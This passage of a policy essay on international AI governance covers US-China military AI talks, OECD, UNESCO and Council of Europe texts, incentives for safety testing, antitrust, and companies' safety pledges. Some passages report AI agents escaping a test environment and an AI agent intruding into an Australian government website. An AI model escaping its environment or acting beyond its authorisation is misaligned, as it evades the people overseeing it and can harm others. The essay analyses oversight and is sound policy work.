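A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. The understanding covers armed forces, so it would affect private developers mainly as military suppliers.

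These agreements only partly fit Drezner's theory. The United States and China bypassed international organisations, and they got further on incident warnings in one summit than the Security Council did in just over three years of discussion. But they have not produced a standard for companies, and other countries gain little from the agreements. For example, a hotline between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about the American AI agent that got into an Australian government website.

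### Standards without one or both powers

If the United States stays out of an international standard, other governments can still apply it to American products sold in their countries. The EU's code shows that most large American developers will accept substantial requirements to keep access to a large market. Smaller countries could gain some of the same power by acting together. If the EU and the governments that signed the Call for Control all made independent testing a condition of sale, a developer that refused would lose hundreds of millions of potential users.

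Governments enforcing a common standard would need evaluators able to run the tests, and they would have to accept that some models might reach their markets late or never. They would also have to stay united if the United States threatened tariffs. A government that depends on American security or chips may decide that the standard is not worth the dispute.

China's absence would matter more for downloadable models than for services sold abroad. Governments could still require tests from the cloud companies that host those models and from the banks and hospitals that use them, but the weights would already be available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

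Even if the United States and China stayed out, a standard could improve how other countries use AI. Health ministries could agree on what a hospital must check before using diagnostic software, and share the results when a product fails. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would have much reason to object, and the vendors are often small firms that cannot ignore a group of national health services. Such an agreement would have helped the patients in the invented case more than most proposals for frontier AI.

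Such a standard would have the least effect on models that their developers never sell. A company can use a powerful model internally, to write code or help build the next model, without approval from regulators in any foreign market. If that model escaped, as OpenAI's agents did from their test environment in July, the company's staff and the government whose law applies to them would be the first able to stop it.

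## Do internationally agreed principles change national law?

If Drezner is right that governments mostly write into international texts what the most powerful of them already want, those texts should rarely lead a country to pass a law it would not have passed anyway. Three texts on AI are old enough to check this against: the OECD's 2019 principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. The first two are not legally binding, while the convention will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force.

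### The OECD principles

The OECD's recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops, sells or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability.

Five further recommendations are for governments and cover research funding, access to data and computing power, flexible regulation, training and support for workers, and international cooperation. The OECD says the 2024 revision added topics including misinformation and deliberate misuse.

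The OECD now counts 47 adherents to its AI principles, including some countries outside the organisation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among them. China, India and Russia have not adhered, although all three endorsed the G20's version.

Twice a year, the OECD invites national officials to report new AI policies to a public database. In a review for its ministers, the OECD (2024) found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye said they had drawn on the principles when writing theirs. However, the OECD was reviewing its own work and relied largely on what governments chose to report. A national strategy is also not a law, and may consist mostly of research grants and training courses.

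### How one definition spread

The clearest sign of the OECD's influence on law is its definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD defined one as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. In November 2023 it dropped "human-defined", added "content" to the list of outputs to cover systems that generate text and images, and noted that some systems keep changing after release. Several later texts use much of the same wording.

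| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy and change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | systems "vary" in both |
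| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | systems "vary" in both |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | has some autonomy and "may" adapt |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | not mentioned |

The Council of Europe copied the OECD's 2023 definition almost exactly, changing little more than "can influence" to "may influence". The EU combined the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions, taking "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from the first and "explicit or implicit objectives" from the second. This may be why *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, traces the AI Act to the 2019 definition, while the OECD says the EU adopted the 2023 one.

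The EU deliberately borrowed from the OECD's definition of AI. The Act's preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, states that its definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The timing is also consistent with this. Two days after the OECD adopted its revision, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the new wording would inform the Act, and EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act a month later. But ideas also passed from the EU to the OECD. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, listed "content" among an AI system's outputs more than two years before the OECD did.

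In the United States, Congress copied the 2019 definition almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act. Custis, Walker and colleagues report that Presidents Biden and Trump used the Act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. So even the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, uses a definition that came largely from an international organisation. When they wrote, Congress had not adopted the 2023 revision, so federal law still used the 2019 definition while Colorado used the revised one.

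In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all existing or proposed legal definitions of AI belong to one of four families. These are based on the OECD's definition, a 2018 US defence law, a 2019 US bill on automated decisions, and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The handbook deals mainly with American law, so it doesn't show what share of legal definitions worldwide are based on the OECD's.

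Elsewhere, national bills and laws vary in how closely they follow the OECD's definition of AI. *International definitions of AI* includes a 2023 Brazilian bill whose definition is close to the OECD's. A Canadian bill in the same collection instead named particular techniques, such as neural networks, although Canada belongs to the OECD and Brazil does not. Japan is also a member and promoted the OECD's principles when it hosted the G20 in 2019, but its 2025 AI law describes AI as technology that substitutes for human abilities such as reasoning and judgement, which differs from the OECD's wording.

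Even where the definitions match, the laws do very different things. The EU uses its definition to decide which products must meet rules backed by fines. Congress used its version in a law to coordinate research and the work of federal agencies. Colorado's law was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, but the state postponed it after companies objected. A copied definition shows that a law's drafters had read the OECD's text, or another law based on it, but not that the law gives anyone more protection.

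Laws that use a shared definition also inherit its faults. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who contributed to *Lineage Entries*, argues that the 2023 version would count an ordinary weather forecasting system as AI but might miss some older rule-based programs. She also finds it unclear what an "implicit" objective is. The law firm White & Case thinks the EU's wording leaves substantial doubt about what the Act covers. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines to clear this up, but they are not binding.

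### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers more subjects than the OECD's AI Principles, including culture, gender equality and the environment. It is also more specific in places. For example, it says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States and Israel were not among them, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018, although *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) calls the text the only international document on AI agreed by all recognised countries. Agreeing to the text is also weak evidence of how a member behaves. China, for example, joined the consensus though it runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. A government that ignores the passage on surveillance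 breaks no binding rule, and UNESCO cannot punish it.

UNESCO puts the text into practice mainly through a readiness assessment. A government volunteers, and a national team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The team consults officials, companies and civil society, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. The assessment measures how prepared a country is to govern AI and does not test any company's product.

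In 2025 UNESCO said that it was working on assessments with more than 70 countries. Far fewer had finished one and published the report.

Chile was among the first countries to finish UNESCO's assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. UNESCO can reasonably claim some credit for the update, which followed soon after the assessment. The bill is harder to attribute to UNESCO because it sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Chile also had an AI policy before the assessment, so its government was already interested in the subject. The assessment may have helped most by giving officials a list of gaps and a reason to bring ministries together.

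UNESCO's definition of AI has spread less than the OECD's. It describes technologies that "integrate models and algorithms" to learn and perform cognitive tasks. None of the four families of definitions that Adams, Bogen and colleagues identified comes from it. However, their handbook covers American law, and UNESCO's definition may be more common elsewhere. UNESCO also did not intend it as a single definition for everyone.

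The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. The withdrawal changes almost nothing legally for American AI companies, because the recommendation never bound them or their government. If Chile passes its bill, American companies will have to follow it when they do business there, whether or not the United States belongs to UNESCO.

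The practical effects of US withdrawal from UNESCO could be larger. The United States has provided about 8% of UNESCO's budget, and losing that money could make it harder for the organisation to help poorer countries with assessments. The United States will also have no vote if members revise the recommendation. The remaining members might find it easier to agree on a stronger text, but the country with most of the leading developers would have had no part in it.

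### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty should be more likely to change national law than non-binding principles. But the negotiators of the Council of Europe's convention gave governments a lot of freedom, particularly in how they deal with private companies.

Many of a state's obligations under the convention are to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. The convention also applies existing human rights to AI rather than creating new ones.

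Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty with a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore. It would still have to show that it had addressed the risks, and to report on this to the other parties.

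A state can also change its choice at any time. The drafters expect governments that start with lighter measures to develop their approach as they regulate more. But Article 3 of the convention does not prevent a government from switching to lighter measures, so a future Norwegian government could replace Norway's strong declaration with one like Ukraine's.

The convention still requires a country without AI rules to set up independent oversight with enough staff, expertise and legal power. If an AI system significantly affects people's human rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that it made or heavily influenced. Each government must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights.

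Two countries show how the convention can influence lawmaking before it enters into force. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify it and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. The government plans to regulate mainly the state's own use of AI, with rules for companies where fundamental rights are at stake. North Macedonia signed the convention in May 2026. According to the news site Meta.mk, its justice minister praised the convention's flexibility, and the next steps are to carry out a review and align national law. Neither country's plans have become law yet.

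Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the 21 are Council of Europe members, and none of those 15 belongs to the EU, which signed and ratified as a bloc. The three ratifications that the convention needs from Council of Europe members will therefore probably come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

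The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. In October 2026 it needed four more ratifications, and even if all four came that December, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

### Would the laws have looked different anyway?

The best evidence of influence would be a government changing its plans because of an international text. Outsiders can rarely see this, so they rely on weaker signs, such as copied wording, citations, timing and differences between countries that joined and those that did not.

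Citations show an idea's origin more clearly than its effect. The OECD reports that Britain's cross-industry AI principles reflect its own. But Britain asked existing regulators to apply those principles rather than putting them into a dedicated AI law. Britain therefore counts as a success for the OECD if the test is whether governments use its principles, but not if the test is legislation.

The timing of changes in national AI strategies gives some support to the view that the OECD influenced them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) coded 74 national strategies and found that explainability and reliability, which both appear in the OECD's 2019 recommendation, became notably more common after 2020. But the ideas were already popular. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found transparency in 73 of the 84 sets of AI principles they reviewed, all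 collected before the OECD adopted its recommendation. A government writing a strategy in 2021 could have taken the idea from many places.

The same study found that 71 of the 74 strategies supported national AI research. The OECD recommends this too, but governments that want a competitive AI industry have reason to fund research without that advice. Fewer strategies dealt with social inclusion and public participation, whose economic benefits to a government are less obvious. This pattern is consistent with the suspicion that countries mainly adopt the international principles that already suit them.

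The OECD's database lists more AI policies per country for adherents to its AI principles than for others. In January 2024 it held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered. That is an average of about 18 for each adherent and 7 for each of the others. However, the comparison is rough because most adherents are rich countries with large civil services, which would probably have had more AI policies even without the principles. They may also be more diligent about reporting to an organisation they belong to. A fairer test would compare countries of similar wealth before and after some of them joined.

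Adherence to the OECD's AI principles does not seem to predict how strict a country's law will be. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared official documents from seven countries and the EU, up to August 2026. South Korea has a comprehensive AI law. Japan's law relies on guidance and has no penalties for companies, Britain uses its existing regulators, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law. All four have adhered to the principles since 2019. China has not adhered to them, but it has binding rules for AI services offered to the public. The paper covers eight cases chosen for variety, which are not a representative sample, and it assesses what governments have written rather than what they enforce.

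*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess whether 24 countries have the means to manage the risks of advanced AI, based on 22 indicators. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

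The report was published through the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, and did not try to measure the OECD's influence. Still, it suggests that the 2019 agreement on accountability has not yet produced many of the systems needed to hold anyone accountable. Governments can set up an AI office or council fairly cheaply, but a working incident-reporting system needs trained staff and companies that report incidents.

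### Do governments sign only what they already do?

The American scholars George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. On this view, a high rate of compliance may only mean that an agreement required little change, so one should measure how far it moves a government from its existing plans.

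The EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI two years after adopting the AI Act. The proposal to ratify, as reproduced by EU Monitor, relied on that Act and other EU law to cover companies, so the EU took on a treaty obligation without needing a new law.

Even the OECD's best-known precedent, its 1980 privacy guidelines, is not clear evidence that agreed principles change national law. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) pointed out that the guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. But Sweden, West Germany and France had data protection laws before the OECD adopted them. The guidelines partly collected what these countries were already doing and made it easier for others to copy.

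That may be the most realistic effect to expect from the AI principles. A government that already has AI experts and a law in progress will probably change little, but a ministry with three people working on AI can save months by starting from a definition and a list of duties that other countries have already argued over. Switzerland and North Macedonia both expect to change their laws in order to ratify, so the objection does not hold everywhere.

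Supporters of common principles also reply that shared terms make the next agreement easier to reach. The Council of Europe's negotiators had to satisfy 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan. They took the OECD's definition partly to harmonise terminology between countries, according to the explanatory report, and so did not have to write their own. Shared terms can also save companies work. The vendor of the skin-cancer software in the invented case could use much the same legal analysis to decide whether its product counts as AI in Brussels and in Denver, even though its duties in the two places would differ.

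These savings are fairly small, because deciding what counts as AI is one of the easier questions. Governments can share a definition and still disagree about which systems are dangerous, who should test them and what happens when one fails. The convention also lets each state add detail to the definition in its own law, so national regulators and courts could gradually come to interpret it differently.

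The OECD's definition is least useful for frontier AI. It covers both a spam filter and the most capable model in the world, so a government that wants special rules for the most capable models needs a narrower term. Lawmakers have mostly looked elsewhere for one. The EU wrote its own definition of a general-purpose AI model, and Adams, Bogen and colleagues group California's 2025 law on frontier models with it. The terms that matter most for the largest developers have so far come from the places with the largest markets and the most developers, much as Drezner would expect.

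## Do companies keep to standards that nobody can enforce?

Most governments have not written the international principles on AI into rules for companies. Until they do, each company decides whether to follow the principles and keep the pledges it signs at summits. Some do both, because customers want safe products or their own staff insist. But companies that build frontier AI also have strong reasons to do less than the principles and pledges require.

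Competition is one reason companies can fail to keep to standards that nobody can enforce. A developer that spends two extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that releases first. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

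Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment that month were running an internal research model. A regulator that tests only the products on sale would not have seen that model.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though within days he said it had no plans to go. Moving is difficult because a large data centre takes years to build and needs a lot of electricity. American law can also still apply to a company based in California when its computers are abroad. But a government that wants the jobs and the data centre may soften a rule before a company moves.

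### Two companies and one test

Suppose two companies are about to release models, and each can test its model fully or skip part of the testing. The numbers in this example are invented and represent each company's earnings.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **Company A skips** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

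If company B tests, company A earns 7 by skipping and only 5 by testing. If B skips, A earns 2 by skipping and only 1 by testing. A therefore earns more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. A pledge to test changes none of these numbers unless a company loses something by breaking it.

Now suppose a regulator has a probability *p* of catching a company that skips testing, and imposes a penalty *F* if it does. The expected penalty for skipping is then *pF*. When the rival tests, skipping brings in 7 − *pF* on average, which is less than the 5 from testing once *pF* is greater than 2. When the rival skips, testing is the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. So when *pF* is greater than 2, each company does best by testing, whatever the other does.

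A penalty of 10 is enough to make both companies test if the regulator catches more than one offender in five. If it catches only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 40. If the penalty is 2 or less, no amount of inspection will make both companies test. When the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other skips testing and takes the market.

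Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep to a standard without a regulator. If A skips a test today, it gains 2, but B may respond by skipping every later test, which leaves A 3 worse off each time. That threat is enough to deter A if A values each round at least 40% as much as the one before it. This works only if B notices that A skipped. It also works badly if the companies think the winner of the current round will dominate for good, because later rounds then matter little.

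The example leaves out some things that favour testing, such as lawsuits by injured customers. It also leaves out the people a dangerous model might hurt.

A common format for incident reports is much easier to agree on. Suppose each company earns 4 if both use the same format and 1 if they use different ones. The companies may argue over whose format to adopt, but once they have chosen one, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs no inspector. Honest reporting is harder to sustain. A company that reports an embarrassing failure may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet, so the decision to report looks more like the decision to test.

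### Competition law

The two companies could try to escape the trap by promising each other to test, but the promise may be illegal if it delays their products. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in California on behalf of other American subscribers, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They say in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*,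 that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In the two-company example, each company may choose to test, and both may ask the government to fine a company that skips testing. The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement between the two companies.

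Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the American government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use both to keep out new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both officials' remarks.

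The closest guidance dates from 2014, when the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq points out that the guidance does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the abilities of their models or the timing of releases. Companies can therefore probably share attack data and incident reports with little legal risk, and perhaps agree on test methods, but agreeing to hold a model back is riskier.

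Governments could remove most of that risk by making the limit a law, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A recommendation from the OECD or the UN would protect them less because it has no legal force, so a court could still ask whether the companies had agreed among themselves to follow it.

### The White House pledges

The best evidence on whether companies keep AI pledges comes from the United States. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guarding model weights and sharing information about risks.

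Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

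| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

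The bottom score is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues give 23% in their results but 17% in their summary. The difference matches the effect of changing one company's score, Palantir's, which is full marks in their table but zero in their text. A low security score is also weaker evidence of a broken promise than other low scores, because describing defences in detail may help thieves.

This caution applies to the whole study to some extent. A "no" means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some companies may have kept promises in private. But if outsiders can't tell, the pledge gives customers and rivals little reason to trust those companies.

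The results on individual questions fit the two-company example fairly well. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let federal evaluators test their models. They were also the only ones to show red-teaming across all the risks listed in the pledge, such as help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

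The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because nobody scored them before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The first group had slightly longer to act, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its members signed early because they were already doing much of what the pledge asked. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same problem about treaties.

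Some promises were so vague that they were almost impossible to break. The companies promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. The researchers gave Meta the point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Meta also said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers disagreed, but there was no agreed test and nobody to settle the dispute.

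A smaller study had reached similar results. One year after the first signatures, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-made content, but less on sharing information and reporting.

### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks before release, reporting a model's limits, securing its weights and helping to develop technical standards. Companies had signed the White House pledges but did not sign this code, so at first it was unclear who was following it.

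In February 2025 the OECD introduced a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies. Its seven sections cover finding risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, public reporting, internal governance, marking AI-made content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The OECD asks companies, for instance, how they classify risks, whether outsiders test their systems and what they do after an incident. It publishes the answers but does not audit them.

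About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

The OECD released a shorter second version in May 2026. IT-Online reported that it is meant to suit small companies and deployers as well as large developers, and that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The OECD invites them to update their answers every year.

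The OECD says the answers are comparable. Each company does answer the same questions, so a reader can put two replies side by side. But companies answer mostly in their own words, which makes it hard to tell who does more. Two developers might both write that outside experts attack their models before release, even if one hired specialists for three months and the other invited a few academics for an afternoon. Neither has to give those details. A hospital choosing between them would learn which topics each company had thought about, but very little about which model was safer.

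Answering the questionnaire also takes a company little effort and may help it win customers. That makes answering more like using the shared incident format than like deciding to test, and probably explains part of the questionnaire's growth. More companies will answer the shorter version, though each may say less.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that could be expensive to keep. They agreed to assess their frontier models for severe risks and to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds.

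The signatories came from more countries than the companies that made the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues list the large American developers, along with Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. A few more companies signed later.

Each company had promised to publish a safety framework, with its thresholds, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This part of the promise is the easiest to check. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI had published one by then. Musk's company xAI had published only a draft. It said the final version would follow within three months, but did not release it until August. Mistral AI and Zhipu were among those that had not published a comparable framework by the deadline.

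Nine of the 16 companies published on time, which is more than one might expect when there was no penalty for breaking the promise. The deadline probably helped, because journalists and campaigners could see who had missed it. Several companies published in the two weeks before it.

The frameworks themselves were weaker. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company can score badly without breaking its commitments, because the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds and decide what protection is adequate.

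The companies can also change the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause follows the reasoning of company A in the example, for which testing fully becomes the worst choice if B skips. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly.

When a company is accused of breaking the commitments, nobody is responsible for deciding whether it did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaching its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text calls for transparency but does not require a report on the day of release, so both sides could find support in it.

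The hardest promise, to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, has rarely been tested in public. OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model after its agents escaped in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight. So a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least after a widely reported accident. It is less clear whether it would slow down over a warning sign that only its own staff had seen.

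### The Paris Call

President Macron launched the newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Governments and companies signed the same text, which has three main parts (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a shared public repository.
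- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and will have ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use.
- All the signatories will work on sharing warnings about serious incidents. Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The promise on outside testing is the most heavily qualified. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks outside testing is inappropriate for its new model could refuse it and still claim to have kept the promise.

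Official copies of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. The text was still open to new signatures, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company. The French and Dutch copies also call for immediate results on "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy.

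Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. No Chinese developer is on either list. As in the two-company example, the signatories test while some of their strongest rivals remain free to skip testing.

The Paris Call also sets no deadline for any of its promises and no common limit on risk. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Voluntary commitments can include deadlines, however. The companies that signed the White House accord, including Google and Meta, agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

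CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but said that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. "Never" is too strong, given how many companies met the Seoul deadline. The standard format for results may well succeed, because developers, governments and customers all benefit from using the same one. The promise of shutdown mechanisms during internal use is more valuable because it covers models that are never sold, but outsiders cannot see whether a company has kept it.

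### Companies that use AI

Most banks, employers and shops that use AI have signed none of these pledges. But the OECD's due diligence guidance covers these businesses, and the guidelines it is based on have had a complaints system since 2000.

A bank that buys software to decide who gets a loan could follow the OECD's six steps. It would first write responsible use of AI into its policies and make a manager answerable for it. It would look for likely harms before using the software, for instance by checking whether applicants from some districts are refused more often than applicants with similar incomes elsewhere. If it found a problem, it would fix the software or stop using it, then keep checking the results. It would tell customers what it had done and reconsider the applications of people it had wrongly refused.

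Under the OECD's guidelines, what the bank should do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is linked to it through a supplier. If the bank caused or contributed to the wrongful refusals, it should stop doing so and help put them right. If it is only linked to a harm, such as a software vendor's mistreatment of the workers who label its data, it should use its influence to get the vendor to stop. A large bank can threaten to cancel the contract, while a small one may have to join with other customers.

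The OECD's guidance may spread partly because it helps companies comply with laws. G&A Institute (2026), an American consultancy, has published a brief for companies on how the guidance corresponds to AI legislation around the world. A bank that has to assess its software under the EU's AI Act can reuse much of that work to follow the OECD's steps.

Every country that adheres to the guidelines must have one of these grievance bodies, called a national contact point. A trade union, a campaign group or an injured person can complain to the contact point, usually in the country where the harm happened. If the company refuses mediation or the talks fail, the contact point publishes a statement, normally with recommendations. Some contact points, such as Britain's, also state whether the company broke the guidelines.

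In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point for the OECD guidelines that Gamma International, a British company, had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied the spyware, but it found that the company's approach to human rights fell short of the guidelines. It recommended changes that it had no power to impose.

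Such complaints seldom help the people harmed. OECD Watch, which supports people who bring them, reviewed 250 complaints from the system's first 15 years and found that 14% had some beneficial result, while only 1% directly improved conditions for the victims. OECD Watch campaigns for a stronger system, so it has an interest in pointing out failures, but companies are free to walk away, which would explain much of the result.

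Governments can penalise companies that refuse to cooperate with the contact point. Canada can withdraw its diplomats' trade support from such a company, and did so in 2015 to China Gold, a mining company based in Vancouver. Losing that support matters to a mining company that needs an embassy's help to get permits. A bank or an AI developer would probably care more about losing public contracts, and a government could make those contracts conditional on cooperation without a new international agreement.

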